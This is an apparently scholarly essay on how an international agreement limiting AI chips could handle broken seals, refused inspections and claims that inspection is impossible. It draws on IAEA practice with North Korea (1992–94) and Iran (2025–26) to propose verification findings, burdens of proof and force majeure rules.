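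The MIRI draft's rule on broken chips covers chips that may not work, and extending it to chips that may be missing would be a fairly small step. The agreement itself should set the rate, and a drafter who wanted to assume a skilled operator could choose the higher rate given earlier.

How well the rule works depends on what the agreement limits. Suppose it capped each host's total computation, and this host's annual allowance was what its 2,048 chips could produce in a year at 40 per cent utilisation. Nine days of 512 chips at the same utilisation would use up about 0.6 per cent of the allowance. The council could deduct that amount without accusing anybody. The host would lose a little computing time if it was innocent, and if it was guilty, the computation it used would at least count against its cap.

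If a cap limits how many chips the host may run, the 512 similarly count towards it until inspectors have seen them. The host must therefore switch off an equal number elsewhere, as suggested earlier for chips it cannot account for.

But the MIRI draft limits individual training runs. The total of 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP exceeds the draft's post-training limit of 10²³, but the host would have broken the ban only if the chips ran, did training rather than answering users' questions with an existing model, worked on a model that existed before the agreement, and put most of the nine days into a single run. The same computation could have gone into 16 separate runs of just under 10²² FLOP, none of which the host would have had to report.

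Treating the total as a breach would therefore presume a particular training run that nobody has seen. This repeats the presumption of diversion, and is arguably worse because a precise figure looks like a measurement. Under limits of this kind, the inspectorate can still publish the 1.6 × 10²³ figure, but only as the most computation the chips are likely to have done at the assumed rate. The council can use the figure to decide how urgent the matter is, but should not count it as evidence of a run.

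Drafters who want the benefit of the counting rule could add a cap on capacity alongside the MIRI draft's limits on training runs. The draft already requires a register of every large set of chips, so the inspectorate would have the numbers it needs.

### Combining the rules

An agreement can use more than one of these rules. The refusal should count as a breach as soon as the deadline passes, and the switch-off of an equal number of chips should begin the same day. Both can take effect without a vote if the treaty text spells them out. This matters a lot under the MIRI draft, where a host on the council could veto any inference against itself.

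Article VI of the draft also presumes approval for sales of AI chips within and between member states, and denial for sales to outsiders. A drafter could adapt this so that a host that refuses a recount moves from the presumption of approval to the presumption of denial until it lets inspectors in. This would be a presumption about licences rather than about guilt. Because the article also covers domestic sales, it would affect even a country that makes its own chips.

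Article VII also allows for chips with a remote off-switch, which the council could use if it cannot verify compliance. A host that kept inspectors out would then lose the use of the chips inside. But Scher and colleagues think such mechanisms still need years of development before rival states could rely on them, and the draft gives control of the switch to a council that acts only by consensus.

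The council should draw an inference from the refusal only as a last step, after the host has also turned down managed access. The inference should be limited to what the host withheld. If the host won't open the bay, the council may infer that some of the chips are no longer inside. To conclude that those chips trained a forbidden model in another building, it would need evidence from that building, such as a power bill, an intercepted message or a witness who worked there.

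## How the IAEA Board finds that it cannot verify

If the host keeps the bay shut, the council cannot tell whether chips are missing. It can still record that nobody has been able to check, and attach consequences to that finding. The IAEA's Board of Governors has had a similar power since the 1970s, under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, and used it against North Korea in 1993.

### How paragraph 19 works

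The IAEA's Director General reports the relevant information to the Board, which examines it and decides whether the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. The decision covers all the material that the state must place under safeguards, whether or not the state has declared it. If the Board finds that the agency cannot verify that none of this material was diverted, it may report the matter to the UN Security Council and take the other measures that the IAEA's Statute allows.

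Two duties restrain the Board. It must take account of how much assurance the safeguards already applied have provided, so one failed camera at a site with intact seals should count for less than a site that inspectors have never entered. It must also give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to provide any reassurance the Board needs.

This second duty helps the Board as well as the state. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, drew on a history of the negotiations to explain that the drafters wanted to protect states from findings on trivial matters. But a state that ignores its chance to explain also gives the Board a further reason to act. That chance matters more because paragraph 22 excludes disputes over these findings from arbitration.

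### Two findings, one of them about breach

Under Article XII.C of the Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it must call on the state to remedy it "forthwith" and must report it to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does not remedy it, the Board may suspend or end the agency's assistance to that state (Fisher, 2023). By 2022 the Board had found six states in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

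| | Non-compliance (Article XII.C) | Inability to verify (paragraph 19) |
|---|---|---|
| What the Board must find | The state broke its safeguards agreement | The agency cannot confirm that there was no diversion |
| Does the Board need proof of diversion? | Only if diversion is the breach in question | No |
| Does the state have to be at fault? | It must have broken a duty | No |
| Report to the Security Council | Compulsory | Optional, on the wording |

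The Board can find that the agency is unable to verify non-diversion without proving diversion, because the finding is about the agency's evidence. If the evidence is missing, the finding is correct whether the material is in a bomb or in a mislabelled drum. A Board that could prove diversion would not need paragraph 19, since it could find non-compliance. Carlson writes that the drafters thought inspectors would seldom obtain such proof. According to the history he used, the paragraph was meant to let the Board act "even when it cannot reach a definitive finding of non-compliance".

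As worded, then, the Board's finding is not a finding of breach. An IAEA booklet describes the same reporting route for cases where the agency cannot verify "owing to technical or other circumstances", which could include an accidental fire.

Carlson, by contrast, treats a report under this paragraph as a report of non-compliance. He takes the word "may" to confirm that the Board can report on sufficient suspicion, not to give it a choice. His reading makes sense when a state has prevented verification by refusing inspectors entry, because refusing to cooperate is itself a serious breach. But it would put a state whose cameras were destroyed by a flood in the same category. The Board has also kept non-compliance and inability to verify in separate paragraphs, both in 1993 and in its June 2025 resolution on Iran, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).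 A chip agreement would do better to keep the two findings separate, as the Board does.

### North Korea's plutonium, 1992 to 1993

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in December 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in April 1992, nearly five years late. In May it sent the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) reports that North Korea also showed the agency less than 100 grams of plutonium. North Korea said that this was all the plutonium it had ever separated, and that it had come from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

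By July the agency's samples had cast doubt on this account. The *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) explains that the plutonium did not match the declared history of the fuel, and that the plutonium and the leftover waste did not fit a single operation. The analyses pointed to several, which meant North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. Inspectors could not tell whether the difference was a few grams or several kilograms.

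More waste would have helped them find out. American satellite images showed two structures of the kind that usually hold nuclear waste. North Korea had not included either in its initial report, and someone had planted trees to disguise them. IAEA officials visited one in September 1992 and saw what looked like a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that it had another level below ground. North Korea refused to allow a second visit or any sampling. It argued that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear work, and it objected to the agency's use of information from a third party.

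Talks in Vienna and in North Korea failed to settle the matter. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, who was then the IAEA's Director General and later led UNMOVIC, formally requested a special inspection. The Board backed him on 25 February. It decided that access to the two sites was "essential and urgent", and told him to report back within one month. (Fischer gives the term as three months, but the resolution sets one.)

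North Korea replied on 10 March that a joint American and South Korean military exercise had put it in a "state of the semi-war", so it could not yet consider admitting inspectors. Two days later it announced its withdrawal from the NPT. Blix answered that withdrawal required three months' notice and that the safeguards agreement remained in force until then. He also offered to discuss arrangements that would ease North Korea's concern for its military secrets without weakening the inspection. The Board met again on 18 March and put off its decision until the end of the month, which gave North Korea 34 days in all. On 30 March North Korea said it was willing to consult on the safeguards agreement, but not to discuss a special inspection.

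In a resolution of 1 April, attached to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General on the Implementation of the Resolution* (1993), the Board found that North Korea was in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It also found, under the North Korean version of paragraph 19, that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. It reported both findings to the Security Council and called on North Korea to remedy its non-compliance by granting access without further delay. According to The Independent, China and Libya voted against the resolution and Pakistan abstained.

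The Board based the first finding on North Korea's denial of access and the second on what the agency could not check as a result. Neither finding required the Board to decide where any plutonium had gone.

The findings came 51 days after Blix's request, which is quick for a dispute between governments but would be slow for missing chips. After 51 days at the lower rate used earlier, 512 missing chips would be within a week of reaching the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban on all training.

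### The fuel rods of May 1994

The findings did not get inspectors into the two sites. In May 1993 the Security Council called on North Korea to comply with its safeguards agreement, by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. In June, North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT a day before it would have taken effect. It then let the agency do little more than maintain its cameras and other monitoring equipment. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), Blix was telling the Board by December that such limited work no longer gave any meaningful assurance.

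The fuel in North Korea's 5-megawatt reactor could also have provided some of the missing history. North Korea claimed that this fuel was the original core. If that was false, an earlier core might have supplied undeclared plutonium. The agency could have tested the claim by measuring the fuel rods, provided it could select particular rods and keep them apart as they came out of the reactor.

In May 1994, 13 months after the Board's findings, North Korea began unloading the reactor quickly and without following the agency's procedure. Late that month, Blix reported that almost half the fuel was out, "in a pattern that has precluded" the full range of measures the agency needed, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). At that rate, the opportunity to take the measurements would be gone within days. On 30 May, the UN Security Council urged North Korea to proceed only in a way that kept the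 measurements possible.

North Korea denied that it was destroying evidence. It had given the agency a description of its own procedure, *The Method for Preserving Technical Possibility of Later Measurements of Fuel Rods* (IAEA, 1994). The head of its atomic energy department accused Blix of a "hasty conclusion" in a letter dated 6 June, which North Korea's ambassador to the UN forwarded to the Security Council (Pak, 1994). According to a British minister's statement to the UK Parliament, Blix had told the Security Council three days earlier that North Korea had no technical or safety reason to begin in May and could have stopped at any time.

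On 10 June the Board concluded that North Korea was "continuing to widen its non-compliance" by preventing the agency from checking the core's history. It also suspended all non-medical technical aid. North Korea left the IAEA three days later.

An agreement with the United States in October 1994 froze the North Korean programme but, by Fischer's estimate, delayed access to the two suspected waste sites by at least five to seven years. In 2000 the agency estimated that it would need three to four years to check North Korea's initial report, but North Korea would not discuss the work. In December 2002 North Korea began cutting the agency's seals and disabling its cameras, then expelled the inspectors. The agency has never been able to verify the report.

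A finding that the agency could not verify therefore did not by itself protect the remaining evidence. For chips, such a finding should extend the freeze on the site until the council closes the case, so that a host that wipes its door logs a year later commits a new breach. A government as determined as North Korea's might have ignored a freeze too. But under a clear rule, removing even the first fuel rod without an inspector's agreement would have been a violation, and the agency would not have spent its last few days arguing about whose procedure was better.

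### Does the rule ask states to prove a negative?

Lawyers still disagree about how far the IAEA may go in looking for undeclared material. Some also object to how much a state must show to satisfy the Board.

Those who read the mandate narrowly can point to INFCIRC/153, which tells the agency to ask for only the minimum information it needs and defines the technical conclusion of its work as the amount of material unaccounted for in each declared area. Until inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme after the 1991 Gulf War, the usual view was that the agency could verify only what a state had declared. Governments then negotiated an Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors more access. If the agency already had the authority to look for hidden material, it is unclear why it needed another treaty. *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), a post on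 the Arms Control Law blog, argues that those negotiations support the narrower reading because the need for new legal authority was a basic issue in them.

Defenders have a good textual answer. Paragraph 2 gives the agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities. Paragraph 19 covers material "required to be safeguarded", not just material already under safeguards. As Carlson argued, a state could otherwise avoid the rules by declaring nothing. Arms Control Law's *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013) reports that the agency stated in a 2013 footnote that the Board had confirmed this wider mandate many times "since as early as 1992". For example, in February 1993 the Board called for the agency to assess whether North Korea's initial report was complete, in a resolution adopted without a vote.

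UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, presents the wider mandate as settled, but not every government has accepted that. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* complained that some member states had reopened the question.

The defenders have the better case on scope, although some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. A board does not acquire powers by repeatedly confirming that it has them. The history that Carlson relied on came from American participants in the negotiations, and it can't be checked against the agency's official records because they are not available. But *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997) notes that the history was completed in 1984, so it can't have been written with the disputes of the 1990s in mind, although Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor had already raised questions about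 what safeguards could detect.

The objection about proof is harder to dismiss. A state that has diverted nothing can open every declared building and still be unable to show that no undeclared one exists. If that is enough for a finding of inability, the Board could make one against almost any state, and politics would determine which states it chose. South Korea and Egypt both failed to declare nuclear material or activities, in cases that reached the Board in 2004 and 2005. The Board considered the breaches serious but stopped short of finding non-compliance. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Goldschmidt (2009), who once ran the agency's safeguards department, asked why the Board had not reported the two cases to the Security Council. He wanted such cases reported more consistently, but the inconsistency he identified also supports those who distrust the Board's discretion.

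Carlson replies that the drafters chose a standard of proof that inspectors could realistically meet. Paragraph 28 sets the aim of detecting diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown", so inspectors do not have to show that the material went into a weapon. But he thinks the Board can conclude that a state diverted material only if the evidence makes diversion more likely than not, and only after investigating any reasonable explanation. When a state has failed to declare something, he would presume that the failure may be part of a diversion and expect the state to rebut that presumption. By his account, South Korea and Egypt could do so because poor training and weak regulation explained what had happened.

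In North Korea's case, the agency had a specific mismatch between plutonium and waste, and it wanted records and access to two named sites. North Korea could have met that request in a few weeks, so it is a poor example of a state that had to prove a negative. The objection would be much stronger if the agency had found no discrepancy and had asked North Korea to show that nothing was hidden anywhere in the country.

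A chip agreement can build in this distinction. The council should have to name the chips, the bay and the dates that the inspectorate cannot verify, and the evidence that would resolve the doubt. In the broken-seal case, the host would have to produce 512 chips with known serial numbers and the logs for nine days. The host should never face a finding merely because inspectors cannot rule out an unknown data centre somewhere else. The agreement should expressly authorise inspectors to look for undeclared chips, but an accusation about such chips needs its own evidence.

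### What a chip council could borrow

The most useful part of the nuclear model is its separate finding that the inspectorate cannot verify. In the broken-seal case, the council could record that the inspectorate cannot account for one bay over nine days, and that the seals on the other three bays, which hold 1,536 chips, are intact. It would make a second finding only if the host had broken a duty, for example by reporting late.

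Public accounts of a decision can easily lose the distinction between finding non-compliance and finding that the Agency cannot verify. The IAEA Board made both findings in one resolution on 1 April 1993, but the IAEA's own fact sheet mentions only non-compliance in its account of that day. A chip council should vote on the two findings separately and publish them as separate documents.

Majority voting is also worth copying. The Board acted in 1993 despite China's opposition, and in September 2026 it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran despite opposition from Russia and China (The Express Tribune, 2026). In the MIRI draft, either founding member could block the equivalent decision. Majority voting would not change that on a council of two, because both members would still have to agree. If the founders will not accept a larger council, they could let the inspectorate issue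 the finding that it cannot verify compliance, because that finding concerns evidence rather than guilt. The council would still decide on breach and penalties. The agreement would then have to exempt this finding from the veto that council members hold over the inspectorate.

The duty to hear the host is a small burden and may end a case early, for instance if the host has a second copy of the door log. Hearing the host can take months, as North Korea had almost nine between the first discrepancies and the findings to explain itself, so it should not delay the recount or lift the freeze. Excluding arbitration is harder to defend for chips, because hosts will want some independent check on a finding that could be used to justify an attack. An arbitrator could review the finding afterwards, while the extra monitoring stays in place.

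### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear work leaves physical evidence. North Korea's own samples contradicted its account two years after the declared operation. In Iran, inspectors found man-made uranium particles at undeclared sites once used by a programme from the early 2000s or earlier. A chip carries no comparable record of where it was last month or what it computed.

A nuclear finding can therefore rest on a measured discrepancy, whereas a chip finding will often rest only on a gap in the footage. Such a gap should carry less weight as evidence of cheating, and it may be impossible to resolve fully because a recount cannot replace lost power and door records. The council needs a way to close these cases with the remaining doubt on record, or every failed camera will count permanently against its host.

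The IAEA also has institutions that a chip agreement would lack at first. Its Board has decades of practice. Besides reports under Article XII.C, its Statute provides a second route to the Security Council, for questions within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. A new chip council would have to establish its procedures during its first disputes, and the accused might be the United States or China.

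A chip agreement might lose less than expected by having no way to refer cases to the Security Council. Fischer criticised the Council's reluctance to act on North Korea, and the two largest AI powers can both veto its resolutions. The agreement should therefore set the penalties for missing or unverified chips, and they should take effect without a Council decision. Switching off an equal number of chips would meet that requirement. It would also put more pressure on a host than the IAEA Board could put on North Korea in June 1994, when the Board chose to withhold technical aid from a country that was about to leave the agency.

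## Iran since June 2025 and the plea that inspection is impossible

A host may also tell the council that it can't let inspectors in because the building has been bombed. Iran has made a version of this argument to the IAEA since Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. Lawyers call this force majeure, an event outside a party's control that makes it impossible to do what it promised. A chip agreement needs a rule on this because data centres can burn down, and rivals can sabotage or bomb them.

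### The finding of 12 June 2025

In a resolution of 12 June 2025, the day before the attacks, the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, had concluded that Iran failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. Iran had kept unidentified nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad until 2018, and inspectors do not know where it went.

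In a separate paragraph, the Board found that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. It told Iran to explain the uranium particles inspectors had found, say where the missing items were, and provide documents and access, none of which concerned a bombed building. According to Worthy News' *IAEA Declares Iran in Breach of Nuclear Safeguards*, the resolution passed by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The Board had to report the finding to the UN Security Council but put off deciding when.

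### How the agency lost track of the uranium

Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three nuclear facilities there on 22 June. According to Grossi's September 2025 IAEA report, the agency stopped its inspections for safety reasons, and Iran agreed. By the end of June the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. The lack of inspections in those first weeks was therefore not an Iranian refusal. But on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and from then on Iran's own decisions also kept inspectors out.

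The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent when the attacks began, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent enriched. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* cites Grossi's warning that the stock could be enough for up to ten bombs, but he added that this did not mean Iran had one.

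Iran may have moved some of this uranium. On 13 June 2025 its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied the same day that Iran had to declare any transfer. In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. It asked to check the inventory, but Iran answered that the tunnels had been "subjected to illegal military attacks".

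The agency aims to detect the diversion of roughly one bomb's worth of such uranium within a month. When Grossi reported to the Board on 13 November 2026, the gap had lasted 518 days. In that time, at the lower rate used earlier, 512 missing chips could have done about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nine times the threshold above which the MIRI draft bans all training.

### The Cairo arrangement

Through the summer of 2025, the agency and Iran disagreed about when Iran should report on its damaged sites. Iran wanted to agree on a new arrangement first, send the report up to a month later, and then negotiate access. The agency wanted the report at once because paragraph 68 of Iran's safeguards agreement requires a special report without delay after such an incident.

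Grossi and Araghchi signed a compromise in Cairo on 9 September, 88 days after the first attacks. According to Grossi's November report, Iran promised to report on the damaged facilities and their nuclear material "at the earliest possible time". Inspections of undamaged sites would continue with notice.

Iran never sent the report. Later in September, it announced that it would suspend the arrangement because UN sanctions were returning (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). It formally ended the arrangement on 20 November, after the Board passed another resolution against Iran. Araghchi complained that the resolution "disrupted the process of interactions and cooperation" (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

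By February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into every undamaged site at least once, except for an unfinished power plant, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the agency stopped its inspections a second time.

A chip agreement should set out this procedure in advance. Two governments that have just fought would find it hard to negotiate whether the report or the arrangement comes first, and a host can abandon a separate deal whenever the council votes against the host. If the procedure is part of the agreement, the host would have to leave the agreement to escape it.

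### The Board's votes

| Date | For, against, abstaining | Main decision |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 19, 3, 11 | Non-compliance over undeclared sites; separately, inability to verify |
| 20 November 2025 | 19, 3, 12 | Iran must account for its uranium and facilities without delay |
| 10 June 2026 | 21, 3, 10 | Iran has not remedied its non-compliance; the agency still cannot verify |
| 9 September 2026 | 23, 3, 8 | Report Iran to the Security Council and the UN General Assembly |

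A settlement was briefly possible between the last two votes. According to the Iranian news site Tabnak, which published Grossi's November 2026 report in Persian, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June. It envisaged a final deal on the enriched uranium, which Iran might dilute on site under the agency's supervision. President Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

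The September resolution reported Iran for the breach that the Board had found before the war. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board when they introduced the resolution that it served "one narrow purpose: to fulfil the Board's statutory obligation" to report the finding of June 2025. The Board had put off doing so in June, September and November 2025, and in March and June 2026, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

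The issue of the lost uranium reached the Security Council less directly. bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) reports that the Board asked Grossi to send the Council the new resolution, two earlier ones and his latest report. In one of the earlier resolutions, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* of 10 June 2026, the Board regretted Iran's "continued failure to remedy its non-compliance" and counted the missing information and access on declared uranium as part of that failure. But the original finding of non-compliance had concerned undeclared sites, and the Board made no new finding over the declared stock.

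Neither that resolution nor the one of November 2025, which the IAEA published in full, mentions the attacks, so the Board did not decide in either whether the attacks excused Iran. The Board also repeated, in nearly the same words as before the war, its finding that the IAEA could not verify Iran's nuclear material. In 2025 the doubt concerned old undeclared material, but by 2026 it also covered a stockpile that inspectors used to check regularly.

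A chip council should open a new case when an attack breaks custody, even if it already has a complaint against the host. Suppose the council finds in May that a host reported a broken seal late, and then a missile hits the same store in June. If the council only recorded that the host had still not remedied the breach, it would blame the host for the missile damage without hearing its excuse.

### Why Iran says it cannot admit inspectors

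In a letter dated 2 February 2026, Iran told the agency that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that they would be inconsistent with its essential security. Grossi quoted the letter in his June report, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). In September Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, called safe access "materially impossible". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he said that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended its safeguards obligations". On his account, the duty still exists but Iran cannot perform it for now. PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that in November he argued that blaming Iran for the gap would reverse cause and effect.

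Iran also sees inspection as a targeting risk. Israel National News reported that Iran's mission in Vienna complained in November that Iran had no assurance that information it gave inspectors would not be used in future military operations. That month Iran, Russia and China told the Board that inspections could resume fully only once hostilities and threats had ended and Iran had credible guarantees against further attack.

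Iran's fear of targeting is reasonable. In November 2025 the Board asked Grossi to include the locations of Iran's uranium in his reports and to send them to the Security Council also. The United States sits on both bodies, so if Iran had disclosed where its surviving uranium was, the reports could have given the locations to a government that had bombed Iran five months earlier and bombed it again 100 days later.

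### How the agency and Western states answer

Grossi accepts that the attacks created an "unprecedented situation", but he maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. He has offered to adapt inspections to Iran's security concerns. In his report of 13 November 2026, he called for "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return, Hürriyet Daily News reported. He also wrote that the agency was "not able to conclude" that no declared material had been diverted.

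The four Western governments acknowledge that safety concerns have affected inspections. But in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they cite the agency's view that there is "no current technical or nuclear safety reason" to keep inspectors out of the damaged facilities. This answers only part of Iran's case, because a building that is free of radiation and safe to walk through may still be the target of another airstrike. One of the four governments had carried out some of the earlier strikes.

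Iran's claim that access was impossible is harder to accept for the eight months between the two rounds of attacks. Iran kept inspectors out of the damaged sites while they were working at undamaged ones. The second round showed that the threat was real, but refusing access because of a threat is different from being unable to give it.

Some of Iran's more recent conditions also undermine the claim that inspection is impossible. In mid-November 2026 Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, said that inspectors would not be allowed into the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that the agency could not demand inspections while it was "unwilling to condemn military attacks", according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear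 Standoff*. If a condemnation from the agency would be enough to open the sites, access is not impossible. Grossi had already gone some way towards condemning the attacks when, on their first day, he told the Board that nuclear facilities must never be attacked and cited resolutions that call such attacks a violation of the UN Charter.

On this evidence, inspections were impossible during the bombing, and Iran refused them on security grounds for much of the remaining time. Some of its security concerns were valid, and a well-drafted agreement would have addressed them.

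### Inspectors at Bushehr

Iran's one working nuclear power plant, at Bushehr, is a useful comparison because it was in the same war. Iran reported attacks on the site to the agency on three dates in March 2026 and again on 27 April. Satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Yet inspectors worked there from 1 to 3 June, starting 35 days after the last report, and Grossi thanked Iran for its cooperation.

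No inspections followed over the summer. Iran let inspectors back into Bushehr from 12 to 15 September, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026), days after the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers. Inspectors could therefore travel and work in Iran during a war if the government was willing.

Bushehr was an easy case, however. The plant's location is well known, and it runs on Russian uranium enriched to only 4.5 per cent, so an attacker would learn little from an inspection. The same is true of the surviving bays of a well-known data centre, so a host should rarely need to keep inspectors out of them. Chips that the host has scattered to protect them from the next raid are more like Iran's missing uranium, because a list of their hiding places would be valuable to an enemy.

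### Which duties an attack should excuse

Suppose a missile destroys one of the host's four storage bays, with 512 registered chips inside. A rule that excused the host from "inspection" would excuse too much, including inspection of the three bays still standing. The excuse should apply to each duty and each building separately, as in this table of drafting suggestions.

| Duty | While attacks continue | Once inspectors can enter safely |
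|---|---|---|
| Report the break | Still due, by any channel that works | Already done |
| List the chips and their condition | Still due, but the host may withhold new locations | Locations due |
| Keep logs and remains | Still due, as far as staff can do it safely | Hand over the logs and show the remains |
| Admit inspectors to the bombed bay | Excused | Due within the normal deadline |
| Admit inspectors to the other bays | Excused only while the site or the route to it is unsafe | Due within the normal deadline |

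Information comes first because the host can provide it without receiving a visitor. Iran's safeguards agreement did not allow it to wait for a ceasefire before reporting on the damaged facilities, and Iran had offered to report within a month of a new arrangement. But if the staff are dead or the rubble is unstable, the host may be able to report truthfully only that 512 chips were in the bay and that it does not know how many survived.

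The agency also treated requests for information separately from requests for access. It wanted to examine the design of Iran's newest enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which it had never visited, and offered to do so at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran. Chip inspectors could likewise read the register and the power records in an office far from where the chips are stored.

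A host under attack will also want to move its chips. The MIRI draft sensibly makes an exception for emergency moves, since nobody should have to leave chips in a burning building. But the host should photograph the serial numbers as it loads the chips, if it safely can. Otherwise it could, like Iraq, be unable to prove what became of missing items.

### Who has to prove the excuse

The host should have to prove the event and its effect on each duty it failed to perform, because it knows what happened at the site. This will often be easy. The agency could confirm some of the damage in Iran from commercial satellite images, and a chip inspectorate could do the same for a bombed data centre.

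Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the attacks began before inspectors could go there. Iran later told the agency that the plant had also been attacked. The agency could not check this because Iran had not told it exactly where the plant was. A host should not be able to plead that damage makes a building impossible to inspect unless it has disclosed the building's location, at least to a small team that has agreed to keep it secret.

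Claims of fire or sabotage are easier to fabricate. A fire may be nobody's fault, it may result from years of neglect, or the host may have set it to cover a theft. The host should therefore have to show that it took the precautions listed in the agreement, such as sprinklers and a second copy of the footage at another site. If it blames a rival for cutting a camera cable, it should produce some evidence of an intruder. If it cannot, the council should treat the camera failure as an ordinary custody break, but it should not assume the host lied.

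Even a proven excuse does not show where the chips are, so the host would still have to account for them.

The second copy of the footage may be the most useful evidence after an attack. If the cameras were sending pictures to another building until the missile hit, the inspectors know the chips were in the bay at that moment. They then have to explain only what happened after the strike, when removing working chips from the ruins would have been difficult and perhaps visible from above.

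### How long the excuse lasts

If a host could refuse access until a war had ended "for good", it could refuse for decades. A chip agreement should instead pause the access deadline for short, renewable periods, say seven days, and require the host to describe a specific danger each time. The host would not be in breach during a pause, but the inspectorate's finding that it cannot verify would remain in force.

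An inspection should still take place if the host faces only a threat of attack, but the host could ask for a smaller team, a night-time visit or a route that it announces only an hour ahead. This rule will sometimes be too strict, because a government may carry out an attack three days after threatening it. A host that can point to preparations for an imminent strike should therefore get its seven days. General hostility should not be enough, because it can last for years.

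The inspectorate should decide whether conditions are safe for its own staff, as the IAEA did in June 2025. If it stays away, the host has not refused inspection. If it offers to come and the host objects, a neutral expert could rule within a day or two on whether the danger is real. Neither side should decide that dispute, because the inspectorate has an interest in getting in and the host may have an interest in keeping it out.

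The earlier proposal to switch off one working chip for every missing one needs an exception here. Without it, if a rival bombed 512 chips, the treaty would require another 512 to be switched off. The switch-off should therefore wait until the inspectorate has offered safe access and the host has refused it.

The exception is risky because chips that survived the missile could complete a forbidden training run in under two months, and a host might prolong the war, or at least keep claiming new dangers, to keep inspectors out. A drafter could limit the exception to 30 days unless attacks on the host's territory were continuing. No fixed limit will suit every war, but a host no longer under attack should not need much longer than that to let inspectors count the remaining chips.

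### When another party caused the break

The United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 and then co-sponsored resolutions demanding that Iran account for the uranium. Iran regards this as the United States taking advantage of its own wrong. Gharibabadi complained that the attackers had disrupted verification and then used "that very disruption as a pretext" for a resolution.

The argument has force against the attacker, but it does not justify ignoring the missing uranium. Other countries did not bomb Iran, and they have just as much reason to want to know where 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium is. Even if the United States had been unable to vote in September 2026, the resolution would presumably have passed by 22 votes to 3. A chip agreement could likewise require the inspectorate to investigate and record its finding whoever caused the break. It could also bar the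 state that caused the break from voting on the consequences or using the resulting gap as evidence that the host diverted chips.

This rule matters especially because the MIRI draft permits attacks on AI hardware. Such an attack may destroy the records that would have shown whether the evidence for it was right. The attacker could then cite the unaccounted-for chips as grounds for attacking again. The agreement should forbid this. It should also require any state that attacks a registered site to tell the inspectorate what it hit and when, and not to attack the site again while inspectors recount the chips. A state willing to go to war might ignore these duties, but its allies would have a clear text to hold it to.

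On a council with only the United States and China as members, barring the attacker from voting would leave the host to judge its own case alone. The inspectorate should therefore make the finding that chips cannot be verified, without a council vote, as suggested earlier. An arbitrator from a third country could decide whether the attack excuses the host.

If it is unclear who carried out a rival's sabotage, the bar cannot apply until someone proves who did. That proof may never come, so the host should have to account for its chips without waiting for it.

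### Keeping inspection data from an attacker

Relations between Iran and the agency were strained over confidential papers before the war. After an inspection of the Fordow enrichment plant in May 2025, two inspectors took some pages describing the facility back to Vienna. The agency returned the pages and called their removal a regrettable oversight that had not compromised security. In August Iran objected to the two inspectors continuing their work. Grossi considered their exclusion unjustified, but a host that has since been bombed will not easily believe that such a mistake was harmless.

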